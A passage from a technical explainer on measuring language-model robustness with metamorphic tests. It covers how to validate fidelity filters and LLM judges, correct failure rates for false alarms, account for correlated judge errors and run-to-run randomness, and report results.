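A test of 10,000 such pairs would produce about 830 violations. Reading 200 of them would give an estimate for *v* of about 46%, plus or minus 7 points, which would put *r* between 3.4% and 4.6%. An error in *q* now has little effect on *r*, because it only changes the divisor slightly.

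The AEON study's figures allow a rough version of this correction. Four programs produced 8,000 texts, and 3,262 of them (41%) led a model to give an answer that was counted as wrong. If 44% of those were false alarms, about 1,435 were false and 1,827 were real errors, so the models failed on about 23% of the texts. The paper mistakenly gives 1,435, the number of false alarms, as the number of real errors.

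A violation that recurs on every run is no evidence that the pair is valid, so rerunning the test can't replace reading the pair. When Cho and colleagues ran each violating pair ten times in total, 46% of the violations caused by a bad transformation recurred every time, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. This makes sense, because when a transformation changes the correct label, a model that labels both texts correctly will keep producing the violation.

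### Counting invalid pairs with a judge

A tester who can't read enough pairs might ask a language model to judge all of them and then correct its count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the standard correction. People label a small sample to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which here mean the share of invalid pairs that it flags and the share of valid pairs that it leaves alone. Then:

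*q* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often reviews of the same scientific paper raised similar points. The judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% on 164 labelled pairs, and the researchers then applied it to 65,704 pairs. Those rates are good but would barely suffice for a fidelity filter. If a judge with the same rates flagged 8% of accepted pairs as invalid, the formula would give *q* = 5.7%. It would give zero if the specificity were really 92%, which 94 labelled examples can't firmly rule out.

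With fewer labels, the formula can give impossible rates. In the study of recommendations, one dataset had only three labelled examples for measuring specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the formula is also unstable when the judge does little better than chance, because the divisor is then close to zero.

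The correction also cannot help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a case in which a judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. If a filter accepts every pair, the pairs may all be fine or the filter may be useless, and only human labels can show which.

Even a successful correction estimates only how many pairs are invalid, not which ones. It also assumes that the judge has the same error rate on every kind of pair. The study of scientific reviews had to assume this for pairs of human reviews because its labelled sample contained no such pairs.

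### What searching does to the error rate

Many tests generate several rewordings of each text and keep one that changes the model's answer. Every extra attempt is another chance to produce an invalid pair. If each of nine candidates independently has a 5% chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one is invalid is:

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37, or 37%

The search selects candidates that change the answer, so the 5% figure for a typical candidate doesn't apply to the ones it picks. With the invented rates used above (*r* = 4% and *s* = 90%), a single rewording produces a false alarm for 4.5% of source texts. If the program makes nine rewordings and picks at random among those that change the answer, it produces a false alarm for about 29% of source texts. The reported success rate would be 54%, compared with 31% if all nine candidates were valid.

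Real candidates are not independent. Many edits can change the sentiment of a mixed review, while a furious one may stay negative through all nine. If the same 5% of texts went wrong every time and the rest never did, the 37% would fall to 5%. The true figure is probably between the two. But many programs try far more than nine candidates. On film-review sentences, TextFooler queried the classifier 77 times per text on average, and Morris and colleagues found that GeneticAttack's search used more than 3,000 queries under the same limits. Not every query tests a finished rewording, but an invalid one still has many chances to succeed.

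The problem can also arise without a deliberate search. Pinneri and Louizos report how often at least one paraphrase in a set changes a guard model's label, so a single bad paraphrase is enough to count against the model. For one guard model, the figure was 83% among replies whose original safety score was in the middle of the range. Larger sets of paraphrases would raise it even if the model and the filter stayed the same.

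The tester should have readers check the texts that the search selected and the filter accepted, because precision measured on random candidates will overstate the filter's precision on these texts. Reporting the failure rate for a single random candidate per text also helps, since it shows how much of the result depends on repeated attempts.

### When the filter is too strict

Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but can hide real faults. Suppose a program produces 1,000 valid rewordings, and a model fails on 1% of the 800 easy ones and 16% of the 200 hard ones. That makes 40 failures, or 4%. A strict filter keeps 720 of the easy rewordings but only 40 of the hard ones, so the model now fails on about 14 of 760, or 1.8%. The filter's precision is perfect because every pair it accepts is valid, but the measured failure rate has fallen by more than half.

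This is likely to happen with filters that favour small edits, because the paraphrases they reject may also be the ones the model most often gets wrong. You can't tell from a lower attack success rate, like that of the stricter version of TextFooler, how many valid rewordings the filter removed.

A sample of rejected pairs can show whether the filter is removing hard cases. Readers first pick out the valid pairs in the sample. The tester then runs the model on them and compares its failure rate with the rate on valid accepted pairs. If the rates are similar, the filter has mostly made the test smaller. If the model fails much more often on the valid rejected pairs, the filter is removing hard cases, and the tester should lower the threshold or report the two rates together.

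### When the filter makes the same mistakes as the model

The filter should be independent of the tested model. In the extreme case, the filter uses the tested model to label both texts and keeps the pair only if the labels match. If the model always gives the same text the same label, the filter removes every pair that would have produced a violation, so the model gets a perfect score however bad it is.

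Using a different model with similar weaknesses as the filter causes a milder version of this effect. The filter tends to reject valid pairs on which the tested model would have failed. It may also accept invalid pairs when both models miss the change in label, and these count as uninformative passes. Both errors lower the observed failure rate, but precision can't detect the first because it is calculated only from accepted pairs.

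Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Models judging other models' answers tended to overrate those weaker than themselves, especially related ones. Kim and colleagues therefore advise checking each combination of judge and tested model against correct labels.

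Kohli's study is closer to what a fidelity filter does, because its judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of human readers only 90.9% of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors may be on items where readers were split, but differences in difficulty, as measured by readers' disagreement, explained only a small part of why the models were wrong together.

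A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was no better than the best single judge, apart from a negligible difference on one dataset.

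Newer models seem to have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing a judge from another company hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a tester would lose a lot of accuracy to gain independence.

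None of these studies measured a fidelity filter and a tested model on the same rewordings, but a tester can do so with the labelled samples. Among the pairs that readers judged valid, the tester compares the filter's rejection rate for pairs on which the model changed its answer with the rate for pairs on which the answer stayed the same. If the filter rejected 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, it would be discarding the model's failures at four times the rate of its successes, and the reported failure rate would be too low. The filter and the model might share mistakes, or the same texts might be hard for both, but the correction is the same.

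### How many pairs to read

For a share *p* measured on *n* randomly chosen pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 pairs and a precision of 95%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true precision is probably between 92% and 98%. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,800 pairs. The 200 pairs also have to come from the group the claim is about. If they cover five tasks and four transformations equally, each combination has only ten pairs, and a single invalid pair changes its precision by 10 points.

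The formula doesn't work when readers find no invalid pairs. In that case, the true share of invalid pairs is probably below 3/*n*. If all 200 pairs in a sample are valid, for example, the share is probably below about 1.5%. Supporting the 99.9% precision that the table called for would take about 3,000 pairs, all valid. For a strong model, reading the violations, perhaps all of them, is therefore more practical than trying to prove that the filter is good enough to make reading unnecessary.

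Several rewordings of one source also provide less information than the same number from different sources, because they tend to be valid or invalid together. The formula for judges applies here too. If the 200 pairs consist of ten rewordings of each of 20 sources, and validity has a correlation of 0.3 within a source, they provide about as much information as 54 independent pairs. The simplest remedy is to take one rewording per source.

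Validating a filter takes a modest amount of time and money. Three readers who each judge 200 accepted pairs, 200 rejected pairs and 200 violations, at half a minute per item, need about 15 hours in total, plus time for the comparisons. Huang and colleagues paid three people a total of £300 to answer 2,000 questions on the study's 500 texts, though the pay was low, at about £5 an hour.

### Two published validations

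Herel and colleagues included human judgments in their main measure, the "real attack success rate". They ran each program on 1,000 texts, had five people rate up to 100 of the successful rewordings, and multiplied the success rate by the share that kept the meaning. For TextFooler with its usual filter, this adjustment lowered the rate from 75% to 20% on offensive tweets and from 69% to 27% on hate speech.

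This is essentially the correction based on reading violations, and it also helps compare filters. Accepting bad rewordings doesn't raise a filter's score, because the readers remove them, and rejecting good ones lowers it, because the filter then finds fewer real faults. A single number therefore reflects both kinds of error. On film reviews, the team's own filter scored 61% and the usual one 42%. With 100 rated pairs, the 42% could be anywhere from about 32% to 51%, so the difference looks real but its size is uncertain.

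The readers' task is less suited to a label test. They compared the two texts and decided whether the meanings were "similar", a word that Morris and colleagues advise against, but they didn't label either text. The figures could be too high if readers accepted a rewrite that reversed the opinion, or too low if they rejected a review that had lost a detail but kept its label.

Pinneri and Louizos validated their judge on sentence pairs from a public similarity benchmark. Herel and colleagues had ruled out such benchmarks because they lack the kinds of sentence that attacks produce. Pinneri and Louizos also used the same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to generate and judge the paraphrases, so the judge might have failed to detect the model's typical mistakes, and the benchmark couldn't reveal this. They wrote and checked two short sets of paraphrases by hand, but used them to test the guard models,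 not the filter.

The paper's main text reports that the judge had over 90% precision on very similar pairs, but the appendix reports only 64% at the working standard of equivalence.

The filter's precision in use depends on how many of the incoming pairs are valid, so neither figure gives it. About a quarter of the benchmark pairs met the standard, and the judge accepted 57% of those and 10% of the others, for a precision of 64%. If 90% of the model's own paraphrases were valid and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, precision would be 98%. If it instead accepted half of the invalid paraphrases, because they are harder to spot than unrelated sentences, precision would be 91%. Reading 200 of the accepted paraphrases would have given a direct measurement of precision.

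## How to read and report a violation

Even when nearly all the pairs are valid, someone still has to interpret each violation. In one example from *LLMORPH*, the input was a short text, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and a question about which geological features glaciers form. The instructions were to use only the given text and to write "unknown" if it held no answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" for the original input and "cirque" after the tester added spaces to it.

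Extra spaces don't affect the correct answer, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong. The paper says that cirques form glaciers, and not the reverse. In fact glaciers do carve cirques, so "cirque" is true, but it is still the wrong answer here because the text doesn't say so and the instructions ruled out other knowledge. A reader who judged the answers without the instructions could easily mistake the correct answer for the wrong one.

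### 36 relations and three models

Cho and colleagues built LLMORPH for a set of experiments in 2025. They applied 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two people or things are related. Each task had 1,000 source texts. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, another open model. On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation.

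That average depends heavily on the choice of relations, whose failure rates ranged from 0% to 80%. One relation near 0% requires that if sentence A implies B and B implies C, then A doesn't contradict C. A model passes unless it answers "contradiction", so the test is very easy. The relation at 80% swaps the two names in a sentence such as "Ann hired Ben" and requires the model to report the opposite relation between them.

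The failure rate also depends on how strictly outputs are compared. Sentiment tests failed 25% of the time, and question-answering tests 12%. But the sentiment task asked for a score, and the tool allows two scores to differ by at most 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a review whose score moves from 0.80 to 0.95 violates the relation, even though both scores are clearly positive.

### Errors that the relation can't detect

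Cho and colleagues had correct labels for the source texts, so they could check the source answers as well as the relations. The table gives each group's approximate share of all tests.

| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the relation still held in nearly three-quarters of those. When the relation requires equal answers, this means the model gave the same wrong answer twice. More rewordings don't help if the model makes the same mistake on all of them, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a basic limitation of tests for hallucination.

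A violation also tells you little about whether the source answer was correct. The next table, calculated from the study's rounded figures, shows how often violations occurred when the source answer was correct and when it was wrong.

| Task | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 18% | 21% |
| Question answering | 12% | 13% |
| Sentiment | 27% | 28% |
| Naming relations | 31% | 34% |

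The two columns are almost the same, so using violations to find wrong answers among the *original* texts would work little better than picking texts at random. The error behind a violation may well be in the answer to the changed text.

The share of tests in which the relation held despite a wrong source answer is probably lower than 27%, because some source answers counted as wrong were correct. In the relation-naming task, 87% of source answers didn't match the label, but Cho and colleagues point out that the dataset accepts only one answer even when several are right. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity". Without this task, the share falls to about 21%.

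If a pair is valid and the relation requires equal answers, the source text's label is also correct for the changed text. A tester with labels can therefore check both answers, which also catches cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to both texts. Cho and colleagues present the 11% of tests in which only the relation failed as evidence that metamorphic testing finds faults that testing with labels misses, but those faults were missed only because the researchers didn't apply the labels to the changed texts. (Their introduction calls the figure 11% of failures, but it is 11% of all tests, including false alarms.)

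### How many violations were real faults

Cho and colleagues judged 62% of the 967 violations they sampled to be real faults. (Their introduction, the tool paper and Terragni give the sample size as 937.) Faulty text changes were the most common cause of false alarms. Some altered the correct answer, and others left it the same when the relation required a different one. Many of the other false alarms occurred because the tool compared the outputs incorrectly.

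The sample gave rare and common kinds of violation equal weight, so the 62% doesn't apply to the violations as a whole. The product of 18% and 62%, about 11%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the true failure rate.

Cho and colleagues also collected false-alarm rates from 15 earlier studies of language software. Each study reported a range, and the table shows the lowest and highest figures for each kind of task.

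| Task | Studies | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% | 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Recognizing names | 1 | 2% | 20% |
| Matching pronouns to names | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2% | 8% |

They conclude that their own rate, 38% on average, is comparable, and Terragni writes that language models "do not make this problem worse". This is a generous reading, because only four of the 15 studies reported a rate as high as 38%, even at the top of their range. The new experiments may have had more false alarms because they applied some relations to tasks the relations weren't designed for. If so, the models didn't cause the increase, but a tester who borrows relations in the same way should expect similar false alarms.

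### Two correct answers in different words

When the model chooses from a fixed list, as in the inference task, comparing its answers causes no false alarms. Free-text answers are much harder to compare. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score was too low for two different ways of saying that the passage gives no answer. In the task of naming relations, 24% arose because the model gave two different but correct descriptions.

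By default, LLMORPH treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8 and as different if it is at most 0.4. A pair that scores 0.6 is neither, so it counts as a violation whether the relation expects equivalent or different answers.

Crude scoring can make a model look far less stable than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on benchmark questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. When they scored one small model, Gemma 2, by the answer option to which it assigned the highest probability, its accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model scored Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On mathematics problems, rules that recognize equivalent expressions gave about the same stability as a language-model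 judge, so one isn't always necessary.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artefact of scoring, which is probably right for average accuracy but not for individual answers. When people checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked under 12 sets of instructions, only 73% of the questions had answers that were all correct or all wrong.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast with paraphrased questions. Across 13 models, paraphrasing usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. But for one small model, the most common result across the paraphrases (correct, wrong or no attempt) differed from the original result on 23% of questions, while accuracy was identical on both measures because the gains and losses cancelled out. A metamorphic test counts changes pair by pair, so it can detect instability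 that a comparison of average accuracy misses.

A similarity score can also miss real faults. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two long answers may be similar overall but differ in a crucial name, number or conclusion. For example, two summaries of a medical report could match in every detail except the diagnosis. Lowering the similarity threshold would remove some false alarms but let more of these faults through. It is usually better to ask for a short answer in a fixed format, or to extract the part that matters and compare only that.

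### What repeating a violation can show

Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 tests that had produced a violation, for a total of ten runs each. The violation appeared in all ten runs for 28% of the tests and only in the first for 8%. By their figures, a violation had roughly a 60% chance of reappearing on any one rerun. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but about 38% of the violations appeared in half the runs or fewer.

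Of the false alarms caused by faulty text changes, 46% recurred in all ten runs. For the main kinds of output-comparison error, the figure was 0% to 11%, because these errors depend on how the model happens to phrase its answer. None of the false alarms about "unknown" answers recurred in all ten runs.

If a violation does not recur every time, the tester should therefore look at the outputs first. But discarding all such violations would hardly help. In the sample that people checked, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred every time, so about 60% of the remaining violations would be real, compared with 62% before. The rule removes most comparison errors, but it also removes most real faults and keeps many of the invalid pairs.

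More runs don't correct a biased comparison either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over runs reduces random variation but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method.

### Rerunning the unchanged text

A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same text will also sometimes do so when the text has been reworded, so repeating a violation doesn't show that the rewording caused it. To separate the effect of the rewording from the model's ordinary variation, the tester has to submit the *unchanged* text more than once. Hyun and colleagues treat this check as a separate relation, under which the same input should give the same output every time.

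Cho and colleagues' 36 relations include one of this kind, which leaves the text unchanged. It failed in 10% of tests. Inserting words, which they tested on almost the same number of pairs, failed in 17%. More than half of the violations after inserted words might therefore have occurred without them. Changing capital letters in a question also failed in about 10% of tests, although the mix of tasks was different. The researchers don't mention the no-change result when they discuss randomness, but it is probably the most useful baseline in the study. It includes both real changes of answer and errors in comparing outputs, both of which also affect the reworded tests.

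Many testers try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next word. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) states that this "removes sampling noise entirely" and attributes all remaining variation to the model itself. Faghih and colleagues make a similar assumption.

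A model run at temperature zero can still give different answers to the same question. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small open model on 3,380 benchmark questions at temperature zero. Restarting the program changed the text of 25% of the answers and changed whether 1.38% of them were correct. When the same questions were also sent in a different order, correctness changed for 1.72%. A server processes several requests together, and the grouping affects how it rounds its calculations. A small rounding difference can change one word, and everything after that word may then change. Long mathematical solutions were the most affected, while short multiple-choice answers hardly changed.

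A single rerun gives a poor estimate of this variation. Pairs of identical runs differed on 25 to 62 questions, so Rane recommends at least three runs. Testers who run a model on their own hardware may be able to eliminate the variation with a setting that makes each calculation independent of the grouping. With this setting, every rerun gave exactly the same text, and the model was only about 4% slower.

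The tester should also rerun the changed text, because rewording may make the model less certain. Suppose there are two labels, and the model answers "positive" with probability *p* for the original and *p*′ for the rewording. The chance that one run on each text gives different labels is:

*p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*)

Two runs on the original differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs on the rewording with probability 2*p*′(1 − *p*′). Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves:

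(*p* − *p*′)²

The excess is zero only if the rewording has no effect on the model's answers. For example, if both probabilities are 0.9, a test that runs each text once has an 18% chance of finding a violation, but the excess is zero. If the rewording lowers the probability to 0.6, the chance of a violation is 42%. Two runs on the original give different answers 18% of the time, and two runs on the rewording do so 48% of the time. The average of these is 33%, so the excess is 42% minus 33%, or 9 percentage points.

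Whether rewording or randomness affects a model's output more depends on the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score progress on a task from images. Repeating the same instruction ten times gave an average standard deviation of 0.09 in the scores, while paraphrasing it gave 0.52. But in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which examined creative writing and idea generation, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variation in how many ideas a model produced, and randomness for 34%.

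### What a report should contain

A failure rate is hard to interpret unless readers know how the tester obtained it. Zheng and colleagues found that studies often leave out basic details such as the model version, the instructions, the number of runs and the method of comparing outputs. The invented example below shows what a short report could include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and relation | Classify film reviews as positive or negative; a paraphrase keeps the label |
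| Model | Exact version, full instructions, temperature and test date |
| Changed texts | 5,000 paraphrases, one per review, by a model not under test |
| Rejected share | The filter rejected 800 paraphrases (16%) |
| Filter errors | 6 of 200 accepted pairs were invalid; 90 of 200 rejected pairs were valid |
| Output comparison | Exact match between labels |
| Observed failure rate | 252 of 4,200 pairs (6.0%) |
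| Real faults | Readers confirmed 151 of the 252 violations |
| Corrected failure rate | 3.7% (95% interval: 3.1% to 4.3%) |
| Unchanged reviews | 1.0% received a different label on a rerun |

The corrected rate of 3.7% is the 151 confirmed faults divided by the number of valid pairs, which is about 97% of 4,200. The interval reflects the limited number of reviews, and the uncertainty about the 97% hardly matters here. Based on the last line, randomness may explain about 1 percentage point of the 3.7%. If the tester had used several relations, each would need its own line, because an average can hide rates as different as 0% and 80%.

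The report should also show some examples, preferably a random selection that includes false alarms, because a few striking mistakes chosen by the tester can make a weak test look convincing. Each example should include both texts, both answers and the readers' verdict, so that other people can judge whether they agree.

### Uses that can tolerate false alarms

The safest use of violations is to find problems to investigate. If 62 out of 100 violations are real, a developer who reads all 100 wastes some time but still finds 62 faults. Cho and colleagues suggest reading the violations from the most reliable relations first, then having people label the texts involved. The labelled texts can become ordinary tests, which can also detect consistent errors.

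They also suggest that false alarms matter less if the violations are used to train a model. This seems doubtful for invalid pairs, because training a model to give the same answer to "The acting is amateurish" and "The acting is enthusiastic" would teach it to ignore a real difference in sentiment.

Comparing versions of one system is another reasonable use. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations designed for the system, running them whenever the model or its instructions change, and tracking the failure rate. Both versions receive the same pairs, so many of the false alarms will be the same in both runs. A sudden rise is therefore worth investigating, even if nobody knows the true rate.

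But the failure rate can rise or fall for other reasons. If the new version has several ways of saying "unknown", it may cause more comparison errors without being any worse. If it calls every review positive, the failure rate falls to zero, though a small set of labelled texts would quickly expose the problem.

Developers should also compare individual answers, not just totals. Rane tested a memory-saving setting that stores some of the model's intermediate results less precisely. Accuracy changed by only 0.13 points, but compared with one earlier run, the setting corrected 63 answers and made 61 correct ones wrong. That is about twice as many changes as reordering the questions would cause.

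### Uses that can't

Ranking models requires much more care. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, Hermes 2 was one of the three models tested and also rewrote the texts for 21 of the 36 relations, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias. All three models received the same rewritten texts, unlike in PromptAttack. Hermes 2 still had the highest failure rate, so any advantage from its own style wasn't enough to put it ahead. LLMORPH uses the tested model as the rewriter by default, so anyone comparing models with it should choose one separate rewriter for all of them.

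The choice of relations can also affect which model looks better. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of text change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. In their results for two leading models from 2025, the model that looks better also depends on the kind of change. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

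| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Typos and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 looks more robust in the first row and less robust in the other two. These figures come from single runs, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the changes from randomness. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning against relying on one kind of change.

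A valid test can still rank models badly, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question has a low failure rate. Such a model scores zero on a measure from Faghih and colleagues, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, so this measure is better to use if labels are available.

Certifying that a model is robust is the most demanding use of these tests. If 1,000 valid, randomly chosen pairs produce no violations, the failure rate for similar pairs is probably below 0.3%. This estimate doesn't cover other text changes or cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to both texts.
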